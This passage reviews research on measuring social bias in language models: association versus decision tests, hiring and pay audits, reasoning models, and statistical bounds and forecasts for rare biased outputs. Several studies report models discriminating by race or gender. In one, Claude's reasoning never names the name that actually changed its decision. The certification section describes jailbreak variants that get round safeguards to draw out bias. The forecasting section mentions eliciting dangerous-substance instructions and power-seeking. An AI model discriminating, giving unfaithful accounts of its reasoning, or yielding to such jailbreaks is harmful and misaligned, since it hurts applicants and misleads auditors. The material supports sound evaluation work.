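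The team applied the same three formulas to every test. If p is the probability of a male or female result for occupation o, or of a stereotyped or anti-stereotyped one, and there are O occupations, then:

$$\text{neutrality}=\frac{1}{O}\sum_o\left|p_o^{\text{male}}-p_o^{\text{female}}\right|\qquad \text{skew}=\frac{1}{O}\sum_o\left(p_o^{\text{male}}-p_o^{\text{female}}\right)\qquad \text{stereotype}=\frac{1}{O}\sum_o\left(p_o^{\text{stereo}}-p_o^{\text{anti}}\right)$$

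A model that makes 90 percent of all characters male scores 0.8 on neutrality and skew but 0 on stereotype. A model that follows the stereotype 90 percent of the time scores 0.8 on neutrality and stereotype but 0 on skew.

Across nine models, the standard scores had no significant correlation with the realistic ones. Choosing the model with the best standard score was no better than chance at finding the least biased model in the realistic tasks. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in Language Models* (2024), gives an example with three sizes of Llama 2. The 13B model was the least biased on all three standard measures, but on only two of the nine combinations of realistic task and formula. A size picked at random would be the least biased on three of the nine, on average.

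The realistic tasks did not predict one another well either, so a model that writes balanced English exercises may still write biased bedtime stories. This is consistent with Bouchouchi's study, in which fine-tuning had uneven effects on those two tasks.

Nine models are too few to rule out a useful correlation, since any correlation between about −0.67 and 0.67 would not be statistically significant. The standard test is also particularly odd, because "Accountant is" rarely continues with "his" or "female", so the score compares words that may all be very improbable. A test with natural sentences might better predict what models do. Lum and colleagues do not present their realistic tasks as validated, and they advise teachers to test the exact use they have in mind.

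### Chilean surnames and matched decisions

Stories leave a character's gender open, but in many decisions a model has information that should determine the answer. Abdullah X tested whether associations with social class predict how models score people in such cases. The study used Chilean surnames because earlier research on more than four million Santiago residents had found that high-status surnames cluster in wealthy neighbourhoods. It compared ten of these elite surnames with ten common ones. Because elite surnames also tend to be rare, it included ten rare surnames with no particular status as a control.

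To measure association, the study had each model divide 100 points among universities of different prestige, and among types of secondary school, according to where a person with a given surname had probably studied. The association gap is the number of points that elite surnames received for high-status options, minus the number for common surnames. To measure decisions, the study wrote 192 profiles of applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. The models scored each profile with an elite surname and with a common one, while the evidence stayed identical. Eight models answered 1,032 prompts each, or 8,256 in total:

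| | Association gap (points) | Decision effect (score points) | Decision effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.6 Flash** | 62.10 | −0.010 | 0.000 |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 53.60 | 0.052 | 0.002 |
| **Mistral Medium 3.5** | 41.75 | −0.068 | −0.002 |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | 40.80 | −1.365 | −0.049 |
| **Qwen 3.7 Max** | 36.85 | 0.536 | 0.031 |
| **DeepSeek V3.2** | 10.00 | −0.026 | −0.021 |
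| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 7.00 | 0.146 | 0.095 |
| **GPT-5.4 Nano** | 6.00 | −1.266 | −0.034 |

The association gap was significant in every model except GPT-5.4 Nano. Elite surnames also received more high-status points than rare ones in all eight models, so rarity does not explain the gap.

The decision effects were close to zero. Noisy data can also produce a non-significant result, so Abdullah X set a margin of 0.10 standard deviations in advance and tested whether each effect lay inside it. An effect at the edge of this margin would move a median applicant only to the 54th percentile. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Mistral and Qwen passed this test. The results for the two GPT models were too imprecise to pass, although an earlier experiment with 2,000 prompts had found almost no effect on academic selection in GPT-5.4 Mini. Llama 4 Maverick slightly favoured elite surnames (p = 0.04), but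 with eight models there is about a one in three chance of at least one significant result even if no model is biased.

Gemini is the clearest case. Even when the models could answer that a surname was not enough evidence, Gemini inferred the status of every elite surname and of none of the others. But these surnames had no detectable effect on the scores it gave. A strong association is therefore not enough to produce a biased decision, even when it appears readily in the model's answers.

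Whether models with stronger associations are more biased in their decisions is a separate question, and here the evidence is much weaker. The correlation across the eight models was 0.201 (p = 0.633). Fisher's transformation gives an approximate 95 percent confidence interval:

$$\operatorname{artanh}(0.201)\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{8-3}}=0.204\pm0.877$$

Converting the two ends back to correlations gives an interval from −0.59 to 0.79. The data are compatible with a strong positive relationship, a fairly strong negative one, or none.

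Even the sign of the correlation depends on the units of the decision effects. The correlation is 0.201 with effects in score points, but −0.19 across the same eight models with standardised effects. The models used the scoring scale very differently. One standard deviation is about 1.5 points for Llama 4 Maverick and 37 for GPT-5.4 Nano, judging by the two columns of decision effects. Most of the effects are also so close to zero that the differences between them are largely noise, which no association score could predict.

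Abdullah X also matched individual elite and common surnames within each model, giving 80 pairs. The correlation was 0.065 (p = 0.565), with an interval from about −0.16 to 0.28 if the pairs are independent. This makes a strong relationship unlikely for these tasks. But each pair's decision effect probably comes from only about 19 profiles, and the noise from such a small sample pulls the correlation towards zero.

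The main tasks also gave the models little reason to use a surname. Every profile contained four kinds of relevant evidence, and the prompt specified how much weight each should get. The results were similar in a smaller set of prompts without the weights, where no difference between elite and common surnames remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Abdullah X had planned to repeat the runs and add an English version, but cancelled both because the study had cost $7.10, more than the preset limit of $6.75.

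### Evidence that biases carry over

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues argue in *Bias after Prompting* (2025) that earlier work made it too easy to conclude that biases do not carry over from a model to its uses. They applied one measure to the same WinoBias sentences in two formats. In the first, the model continued the text, and they treat the bias measured this way as its underlying bias. In the second, it answered a multiple-choice question, with or without solved examples. The measure, an occupation's selection bias, is how often the model picks that occupation when the sentence contains a male pronoun, minus how often it does with a female one. If a model picks "carpenter" 90 percent of the time with "he" and 40 percent with "she", the selection bias is 50 points.

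In four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the correlation between the two formats across 40 occupations was at least 0.94. It stayed at 0.90 or higher in Llama 3 8B when the team varied the number and content of the solved examples. On BBQ questions, the lowest correlation was 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion, 0.47 for sexual orientation and 0.42 for nationality.

A high correlation means that the occupations kept their order, but the size of the bias can still change. In Llama 3 70B, the average selection bias fell from 22.0 points in the first format to 9.9 in the second. Changing the prompt can also change the order. Telling Llama 3 8B that most people in each stereotypically female job are men, and that most people in each stereotypically male job are women, lowered the correlation from 0.98 to −0.47.

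Both formats test who a pronoun refers to in the same sentence, so this experiment is closer to a check of reliability than to a forecast about a new task. It does show that a bias measured by having a model continue text can persist when the format changes to question answering. Sivakumar and colleagues do not claim that the bias in continuing text causes the bias in answering questions.

Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, came closer to a causal test by reducing associations and then measuring decisions. They began with questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", for which the model assigns probabilities to "women" and "men". The association gap is the absolute difference between the two probabilities after rescaling them to add up to 1. The team then trained three models to minimise:

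$$L=-\lambda_1L_{\text{unlearn}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{learn}}+\lambda_3L_{\text{gap}}+\lambda_4L_{\text{norm}}$$

The first term makes the stereotyped answer less likely, and the second makes the other answer more likely. The third penalises any difference in probability between the two answers, and the fourth keeps the model's answers to neutral prompts close to the original. Without the third term, Gemma went from favouring the stereotyped answer to giving it almost no probability.

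The researchers next trained the original and modified models to predict employment, income above $50,000, and credit risk from descriptions of people. One of their measures was the demographic parity gap, the difference between the shares of women and men who receive a positive prediction. The table shows each gap before and after the reduction in associations:

| | Association | Employment | Income | Credit |
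|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 0.560 → 0.059 | 0.051 → 0.045 | 0.308 → 0.303 | 0.050 → 0.118 |
| **Gemma 2 2B** | 0.614 → 0.092 | 0.047 → 0.039 | 0.313 → 0.303 | 0.107 → 0.078 |
| **Phi-3 Mini** | 0.418 → 0.029 | 0.075 → 0.073 | 0.342 → 0.331 | 0.138 → 0.070 |

Across three fairness measures, fairness improved in 23 of 27 comparisons. Sign tests, which count improvements but ignore their size, were significant for demographic parity and equality of error rates (both p = 0.019), but not for equal accuracy (p = 0.089). Each test assumes that its nine comparisons are independent, although they come from only three modified models.

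Most of the improvements are tiny compared with the change in associations. In Llama, the association gap shrank by 89 percent and the income gap by less than 2 percent. This may be because most of the income gap comes from the income data. A simple logistic regression, which has no associations from pre-training, had a gap of 0.326. Comparing predictions for the same person described as a man and as a woman would show more directly how much of the gap is due to bias.

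The larger changes in the credit results went in both directions, and Arzaghi and colleagues attribute the models' low accuracy there to the small dataset. The experiment also lacks a control in which the models get the same amount of training on something unrelated to gender, so extra training in general might explain some of the improvement. Phi had the smallest reduction in associations but was the only model to improve on all nine comparisons. Arzaghi and colleagues write that they have not established a direct or monotonic relationship.

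### Why the studies disagree

Abramski and colleagues suggest that the weak correlations come from studies that measured associations inside models, and that associations measured through prompts predict behaviour better. This can't be the whole explanation, because the surname study measured associations through prompts and found no reliable relationship with behaviour. Using the same formula for both tests, as Lum and colleagues did, isn't enough to produce high correlations either. The high correlations in Sivakumar's study came from also keeping the sentences the same.

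A similar match between test and task may explain a result in text summarisation by Ladhak and colleagues (2023), which Arzaghi and colleagues list among the stronger links between bias scores and model behaviour. According to Lum and colleagues, the experiment first tested whether a model associates a name with a nationality. It then put a Japanese name into the biography of a French person to see whether the summary would call the person Japanese. The summarisation task depends on the same association that the first test measures.

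Studies also differ in what they rank. Sivakumar and colleagues ranked occupations within one model, as did Bouchouchi and colleagues when they compared latent scores with generated text. Cao, Lum and Abdullah X ranked models. A score can succeed at one and fail at the other, as in this imaginary example:

| | Nurse | Librarian | Cashier | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A, association score** | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
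| **Model A, decision effect** | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| **Model B, association score** | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| **Model B, decision effect** | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Within each model, the association score correlates perfectly with the decision effect, so it correctly identifies nursing as the occupation to check first. But a company choosing between the models by their association scores would pick B, which has the lower score but four times the decision effect.

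Sivakumar's own results include a milder case. Llama 3 8B had the highest average selection bias of the four models when it continued text, at 36.9 points. When it answered questions after three solved examples, it had the second lowest, at 25.7, below Mistral at 29.2 and Falcon at 27.1.

Correlations within a model are also easier to obtain. Nurses and carpenters differ greatly in how often text describes them as women, so any two measures that reflect this difference will correlate. Sivakumar and colleagues found that Llama's biases mirror the make-up of the workforce. Employment statistics might therefore predict the order of the occupations almost as well as a bias score does. A fair test of the score would measure how much it improves predictions made from those statistics.

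How biased a model's behaviour is also depends on the evidence it has. Some WinoBias sentences make clear who the pronoun refers to, and others leave it open. When Llama 3 8B answered questions without solved examples, its average selection bias was 48.7 points on the ambiguous sentences and 7.3 on the clear ones. The surname study's profiles resemble the clear sentences, while a bedtime story resembles the ambiguous ones. An association might therefore predict behaviour well when the evidence is ambiguous, but have almost no bias to predict when it is clear.

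Unreliable scores hide relationships that do exist. If R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of two scores, the correlation a study can expect to observe is:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2}$$

If the true correlation is 0.7 and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.76 and 0.40, the expected observed correlation is 0.39. With eight models, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be significant, so a study of that size would usually miss the relationship. Small samples can't explain every weak result, because Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained hundreds of systems. But those systems were variants of two kinds of word vector, so they provide little evidence about differences between today's models.

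A study would need about 29 models to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 across them, and more if several came from the same family. With eight models, the chance is about 23 percent. A better study would also use the same occupations in both tests, repeat each test to estimate its reliability, and include decisions with and without clear evidence. It should be affordable, since the 8,256 responses in the surname study cost about three dollars.

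## Conditions under which bias appears

A weak correlation between association scores and decisions could mean that associations rarely affect decisions, or that they do so only in some situations. Social scientists use the term "boundary conditions" for the circumstances that determine whether an effect appears. A tester can identify one for a language model by changing a single circumstance and checking whether the bias appears or disappears. Several well-known studies changed more than one circumstance at once, so it is often unclear which change made the difference.

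### The EcoLevels framework

Morehouse and colleagues designed the EcoLevels framework to organise this search and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. It classifies bias tests by level and by ecological validity, which is how closely a test resembles the task the researcher cares about. A test's ecological validity therefore depends on the research question. For example, WinoBias suits a study of how models interpret pronouns, but not a study of hiring.

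The framework has three levels. Association tests measure links that should persist across tasks, such as which name a model pairs with "surgeon". Task-dependent decisions are responses to a defined but artificial problem, such as a BBQ question. Naturalistic output comes from requests that real users might make, such as asking for a cover letter. The boundaries are blurred, since completing a sentence counts as an association test but becomes a task-dependent decision if the completion has to rhyme.

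Morehouse and colleagues sorted 24 tests of gender bias into 12 association tests, five task-dependent decisions and seven tests of naturalistic output. This distinction helps explain why models can pair "surgeon" with John but score men's and women's résumés almost equally. The pairings are associations and the résumé scores are naturalistic output, so the correspondence principle gives little reason to expect them to agree. Developers may also have trained models specifically to score résumés fairly.

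EcoLevels makes four predictions:

- Within one model, tests at the same level correlate more strongly than tests at different levels.
- Association tests match real workforce figures most closely, because alignment training affects them least.
- Models differ most on tests that alignment training strongly affects, such as those about hiring or elections.
- Biases are weaker for prominent groups and high-stakes subjects, which developers watch closely, than for characteristics such as weight, age or disability.

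Morehouse and colleagues did not test these predictions, but other studies bear on some of them. Lum and colleagues found that results from three naturalistic tasks (bedtime stories, user profiles and English exercises) did not predict one another well. This is only weak evidence against the first prediction, because the study compared models with one another and the prediction is about tests within one model. Wang, Shen and Thaler found that alignment training increased the penalty for disabled applicants, which fits the fourth prediction. But it also increased the advantages for women and Black applicants, so developers' attention may change the direction of a bias without making it smaller. A direct test would examine the same occupations at all three levels in the same models.

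### Missing evidence

Abdullah X describes BBQ's ambiguous questions as an "evidential vacuum" that stereotypes may fill. The WinoBias results fit this description, since Llama 3 8B was far more biased when a sentence didn't make clear whom the pronoun referred to. But the model had to name someone in that test, and missing evidence may not lead to bias when a model can answer "unknown".

Luo, Maab and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation*, ran six open models on both kinds of BBQ question. For ambiguous questions, their bias score is the usual BBQ score without its sign. For clear questions, it is the gap in accuracy, in either direction, between questions whose right answer fits the stereotype and questions whose right answer contradicts it. A model that always follows the stereotype scores 100 on both. The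 models whose names begin with "R1" write out their reasoning before they answer:

| | Accuracy, ambiguous | Bias, ambiguous | Accuracy, clear | Bias, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | 92.9 | 3.4 | 83.6 | 10.8 |
| **R1-Qwen 7B** | 84.3 | 6.6 | 86.2 | 5.9 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 80.0 | 7.1 | 87.7 | 5.4 |
| **R1-Llama 8B** | 78.9 | 7.9 | 90.5 | 7.5 |
| **Qwen 2.5 32B** | 98.7 | 1.0 | 89.7 | 3.7 |
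| **R1-Qwen 32B** | 91.7 | 5.2 | 95.4 | 1.2 |

The two ordinary Qwen models were more biased when the question gave enough evidence to answer it. They answered "unknown" to nearly all the ambiguous questions, so few of those answers could show bias, but they made more mistakes on the clear questions. Missing evidence therefore leads to bias mainly when a model guesses instead of answering "unknown".

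Two studies of 2026 models are consistent with this. Enkrypt AI's study gave models no evidence about who should receive authority or resources, and their answers nearly always followed the stereotype. Abdullah X's study gave models plenty of evidence about each applicant, and surnames barely affected the applicants' scores. The studies used different groups and tasks, so the comparison is only indirect.

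### Groups described but not named

Bias tests usually name both the group and the stereotyped trait, which makes them easy for a model to recognise. *Beneath the Surface* (Pan, Raj and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Hidden Bias Benchmark, which avoids naming either. It uses 1,547 pairs of opposite traits, such as being good and bad at maths, from four existing benchmarks. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote a short scene, such as a character at a table covered in textbooks, and two continuations that show the traits through behaviour. Different versions of the scene imply the character's group through details, such as the names Margaret and George for gender, or a grandmother in a nursing home and a daughter in her first year of college for age.

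Each model answered every question at least ten times. If P₁(A) and P₂(A) are the percentages of answers that choose continuation A in the two versions, the score for the pair is:

$$S=\left|P_1(A)-P_2(A)\right|$$

Pan and colleagues counted a pair as biased if the score was at least 20, and averaged only those pairs' scores. GPT-4o had 45,244 biased pairs out of 103,649, with an average score of 69.5. The three Llama models had similar numbers of biased pairs, but their averages were between 28 and 29.

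Chance could explain nearly all of the Llama results. If a model ignored the character and chose between the two continuations with equal probability, two batches of ten answers would still differ by at least 20 points about half the time, and those differences would average 28.6 points. The Llama models reached the 20-point threshold on 41 to 46 percent of pairs. GPT-4o's average is much too high for chance to explain, so the descriptions did affect its answers. But a tiny change in preferences can flip every answer in a forced choice, so the high average does not show that GPT-4o has stronger associations than Llama.

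The paper also compares GPT-4o's scores on 477 stereotypes that appear in both benchmarks. The BBQ score was −0.0008, while the score on the new benchmark was 66.93 out of 100. The two scores measure different things, because opposite biases cancel in the BBQ score but not in the new one, and BBQ offers "unknown" as an answer. The new score also counts any difference between groups, including differences that the description might justify, since a nursing home resident and a college student, for example, differ in more than age.

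The benchmark's results suggest that describing a group instead of naming it makes little difference. Pan and colleagues used four types of description for gender, from the most implicit to the most explicit. GPT-4o had 707 biased pairs out of 1,547 with the most implicit type and 701 with the most explicit. The contrast with BBQ is more plausibly due to the benchmark's lack of an "unknown" option.

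Karvonen and Marks provide better evidence that an indirect cue can affect a decision. They added an alumni group to anonymous résumés, from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured the candidates from Howard and Morehouse. The colleges may also differ in prestige, but the gap shrank when the researchers edited a race direction they had built from other texts, which suggests that the models were responding to race.

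### Acting as a person

Li, Shirado and Das (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, compared models' answers to questions about groups with the choices the same models made while playing members of those groups. A model first wrote a persona with a given gender, race or political ideology. It then made a choice as that person: whether to evacuate before a possible flood, join a protest against official advice, share a negative article about a political opponent, or train as an astronaut or a plumber. Li and colleagues generated 100 personas for each group and measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates r of a given choice:

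$$\text{gap}=\max_g r_g-\min_g r_g$$

In the question version, the model learned that someone had evacuated, for example, and picked the person's most likely gender from a list that included "unknown". Three characteristics and four scenarios made 12 cases. The table shows how many had a significant gap, with the average gap in brackets:

| | Questions | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3** | 12 (0.81) | 2 (0.07) |
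| **GPT-3.5 Turbo** | 9 (0.74) | 10 (0.55) |
| **GPT-4 Turbo** | 0 (0.00) | 9 (0.51) |
| **GPT-4o** | 1 (0.08) | 11 (0.55) |

Some of GPT-4o's gaps between groups were extreme. Ninety-nine of the 100 Asian personas stayed away from the protest, while every Black and Native American persona joined it.

A further experiment shows that role-play alone doesn't explain these gaps. When GPT-4o wrote the personas for the flood scenario, the prompt included a question about how likely each person was to evacuate, so GPT-4o could write a stereotyped choice into the persona and then follow it. When Li and colleagues left that question out, or used only a name and a group label, GPT-4o showed no significant gap by gender or race in this scenario. Gaps between political groups depended less on the question.

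The personas also exaggerated whichever characteristic was included in the prompt. On average, 73 percent of personas with a stated gender evacuated, compared with 39 percent of those with a stated ideology, even though everyone in the second group would also have a gender. GPT-3's small gaps don't show that it is fair, because most of its personas made the same choice regardless of how the prompt described them.

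Whether such a gap is a social bias depends on what the model is used for. Studies of real disasters find that women evacuate more often than men, so a simulation for emergency planners should probably include that difference. But a split of 99 to 0 over a protest would mislead anyone who used the simulation. Both this study and the Hidden Bias Benchmark tested only models released in 2024 or earlier, so their findings may not hold for models released in 2026.

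### Realistic hiring prompts

A hiring study by Karvonen and Marks gives the clearest example of bias that appears when the prompt changes. They gave models the same résumés under different names and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. With simple prompts, interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by about 2 percentage points or less. They then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 to 11 points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points.

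Every significant gap favoured Black over white candidates or women over men, and the gender gaps were generally smaller. The gaps stayed about the same when Karvonen and Marks deleted phrases that might have encouraged them, such as the mention of people from all backgrounds on Meta's page. Details about General Motors and Palantir had a similar effect to those about Meta.

Part of the increase may simply come from the lower acceptance rate. Mistral accepted 87 percent of candidates in the simple version, so few were close to being rejected. It accepted 40 percent in the realistic version, where a small shift in the rating could change more decisions. If ratings follow a normal distribution and a name shifts them by a fixed amount, this change in the acceptance rate would widen a gap of 2 points to about 3.6. The actual gap was 11 points, so the added details probably also made the model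 respond more strongly to the names. Audits should therefore use the acceptance rate that the employer plans to use.

Newer models also tend to favour Black applicants and women in simpler prompts. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 on 24,024 matched pairs of Black and white applicants. GPT-3.5 Turbo called back white applicants 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white applicants, and nine favoured Black applicants by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Ten of the 12 later models with complete gender data favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

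These prompts included the employer's name and location but no description of the company's culture and no instruction to be selective. They therefore support the finding about direction but don't show whether realistic details still increase the gap in 2026 models. The apparent reversal since 2023 is also based on a single older model.

The direction of the bias can depend on what the employer asks the model for. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, a 2026 study of hiring in Japan, cites earlier research in which nearly all of 22 models preferred women across 70 professions. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and rated her as more qualified, but they recommended lower pay for her.

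Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, also found a pay gap. They had five older models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, acting either as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior hiring expert. All ten combinations of model and role gave the male versions of the résumés a higher average estimate, by 1.0 to 2.8 percent. The male and female versions also used different adjectives, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. With identical descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. An auditor who checked only interview decisions could therefore conclude that a model favours women and miss a bias against them in pay.

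### Reasoning before answering

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they give a final answer. Apsel and Jones, in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, ran the word association test by Bai and colleagues on 15 stereotypes, with and without this step. A score of 0 means no lean:

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
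| **GPT-4.1 and o3** | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| **Claude Opus 4.1** | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Claude's result is the most informative because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. The OpenAI figures come from two models, so other differences between them could explain the drop. Llama has no such switch, so the researchers prompted it to think step by step.

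Apsel and Jones checked whether reasoning weakens associations in general by repeating the test with neutral words that usually appear in good or bad contexts, such as "restore" and "cause". Reasoning did not reduce these associations. They suggest that reasoning may instead help some models apply values from alignment training. This test had only 50 answers per model and setting, compared with 750 in the main experiment, so it could have missed a small effect.

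Reasoning had the largest effect on the link between race and guilt, and almost no effect on stereotypes about skin tone. Words such as "dark" and "light" have many meanings unrelated to people, so the models may not have recognised them as references to skin tone, much as Llama 3 treated "black" and "white" as colours.

Luo and colleagues seem to have found the opposite on BBQ. In the table above, all three reasoning models were less accurate and more biased on ambiguous questions than the ordinary models of the same size. In one example, R1-Llama correctly concluded that the answer was unknown, but then made assumptions about age and technology and chose a stereotyped answer. However, the models in each pair also differ in their training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

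When Luo and colleagues made the reasoning models skip the reasoning step, bias increased. R1-Qwen 7B's accuracy on ambiguous questions fell from 84.3 to 26.1 percent, and its bias score rose from 6.6 to 13.1. The models also became less accurate on clear questions, so some of the extra bias may come from a general drop in performance when models that depend on reasoning can't use it.

The length of the reasoning was a poor guide to whether an answer would be wrong, but its content may be a better one. Three annotators read the reasoning behind 300 wrong answers and found that it repeated a stereotype in 85 percent of cases and included invented information in 74 percent. Without the same figures for correct answers, we can't tell how well these faults predict a biased answer. Asking R1-Llama to check its reasoning for both faults cut its bias score on ambiguous questions from 7.9 to 4.0.

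These results are compatible if the effect of reasoning depends on the task. In the association test, reasoning gives the model a chance to detect a stereotyped pattern and balance its answers. On an ambiguous BBQ question, the model can give the correct answer immediately, and further reasoning creates more chances to change it. The effect can also depend on the prompt. In the hiring study by Karvonen and Marks, a sentence or two of reasoning removed the racial gap in three leading models, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier.

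Reading a model's reasoning is not a reliable way to detect bias. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (2025) found that the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answer was always below 0.6, although it counted every wrong answer as biased. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. For one résumé with a military background, Claude described the skills as transferable and accepted Tamika Williams. When the name on the same résumé was Todd Baker, Claude rejected him and gave his lack of experience at a modern technology company as one reason.

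## Forecasting how often biased outputs will occur

An employer may know that a certain hiring prompt brings out a bias without knowing how many of next year's applicants the bias will affect. Estimating that number requires the probability of a biased response. The simplest way to get it is to sample requests like those the model will receive and count the biased responses. If biased responses are too rare to turn up in a sample, the tester has to extrapolate. Some researchers also try to identify individual biased responses, but their methods mostly work on text the model has already written.

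### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a tester draws 300 requests at random and finds no biased responses. If the true rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

The clean test is therefore compatible with a rate of about 1 percent, or 10,000 biased responses in a million uses. The bound is roughly 3/n for n clean responses, so ruling out more than 100 biased responses in a million takes about 30,000 clean ones. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which also works when some responses are biased, splits the 5 percent between a lower and an upper bound. For 300 clean responses, it runs from 0 to 1.2 percent.

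*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses this interval in a framework called LLMCert-B (QuaCer-B in an earlier draft). Each test case is a set of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, such as two requests to complete the same sentence about a profession, one for a man and one for a woman. An automatic detector compares the responses and labels the set biased or unbiased. The "certificate" is an interval for the probability that a random set from a stated distribution is unbiased.

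The team took 250 sentence openings about professions and put different kinds of text in front of them. One kind was a string of random tokens. Another was a variant of a jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's safeguards, with instructions from other jailbreaks mixed in and some tokens changed at random. They drew 50 samples of each kind for every opening. The table gives the percentage of biased sets, with the average lower and upper bounds in the last two columns:

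| | No added text | Original jailbreak | Random tokens | Varied jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral 7B** | 0.0 | 59.0 | 0–8 | 58–78 |
| **GPT-3.5** | 0.5 | 49.8 | 0–8 | 33–56 |
| **Gemini 1.0 Pro** | 0.8 | 25.9 | 0–8 | 17–40 |
| **GPT-4** | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0–8 | 4–20 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0–7 | 0–8 |

These models are old, but GPT-4's results show why a bound holds only for the distribution of prompts the tester sampled from. The original jailbreak almost never worked on GPT-4, while its variants produced bias far more often. Neither rate is a good guide to how often recruiters or teachers would see biased outputs, because they don't begin their requests with scrambled jailbreaks. Results from the benchmark in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) may also be a poor guide to ordinary use, because it keeps only questions that scored highly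 for eliciting bias.

Fifty samples is also a small number. Even if all 50 are unbiased, the interval extends to 7 percent, which allows about 70,000 biased responses in a million. Averaging 250 such intervals doesn't make them narrower. A tester who wanted the average rate over all the openings could instead pool the 12,500 samples. If all of them were unbiased, the upper bound would be about 0.03 percent. That bound would apply to new random text in front of the same 250 openings, but not to new openings.

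The bound also applies only to responses that the detector flags. Chaudhary and colleagues found that their detector agreed with human judgments in 76 percent of cases. If a detector missed half of all biased responses, a bound of 1 percent on flagged responses would allow a true rate of up to 2 percent. Refusals also count as unbiased, and several models got good results partly by declining to answer.

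### Extrapolating from a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a method for predicting behaviours that may not appear in a test at all. They start from a prompt's elicitation probability, the share of responses that would show the behaviour if the model answered the same prompt many times. A prompt with an elicitation probability of one in a thousand can look harmless when a tester samples only one response. Much of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so the team forecasts how the highest probabilities grow as users send more prompts.

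They convert each elicitation probability p into a score ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that among the highest scores the logarithm of the share of prompts above ψ lies close to a straight line:

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)\qquad\qquad \log(\text{share above }\psi)=a\psi+b$$

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score that about one prompt in n exceeds:

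$$\psi_n=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}$$

(The paper prints a minus sign before b, but its previous line implies a plus.) In practice, this means that −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In this imaginary example the factor is 0.75:

| Share of prompts | −log₁₀ p | Elicitation probability exceeded | |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 in 100** | 4 | 0.0001 | Measured |
| **1 in 1,000** | 3 | 0.001 | Measured |
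| **1 in 10,000** | 2.25 | 0.006 | Forecast |
| **1 in 100,000** | 1.69 | 0.02 | Forecast |

No prompt in the test looked dangerous, but the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 prompts will produce the behaviour about one time in 50.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the prompt-set sizes they tried, 72 percent were that close, and the typical error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only those with the highest probabilities. The test prompts always came from the same distribution as the larger set, so the results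 don't show what happens when users change their behaviour.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often models choose actions such as seeking power, but they did not apply the method to social bias. One problem with doing so is that they mostly forecast the worst prompt or the chance of at least one failure. This makes sense if a single set of instructions for a poison could be catastrophic, but for bias, the expected number of affected people usually matters more. If the average elicitation probability is one in 100,000, a million uses will almost certainly produce at least one biased response, but the expected number of such responses is only ten.

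The other problem is that a biased decision may not be visible in any single response. Suppose a model accepts a résumé with probability p_w under a white name and p_b under a Black name, and decides independently each time. It accepts only the white candidate with probability p_w(1 − p_b). This is 25 percent if both probabilities are 0.5, even though the model isn't biased. Subtracting the probability of the reverse outcome leaves the actual gap:

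$$p_w(1-p_b)-p_b(1-p_w)=p_w-p_b$$
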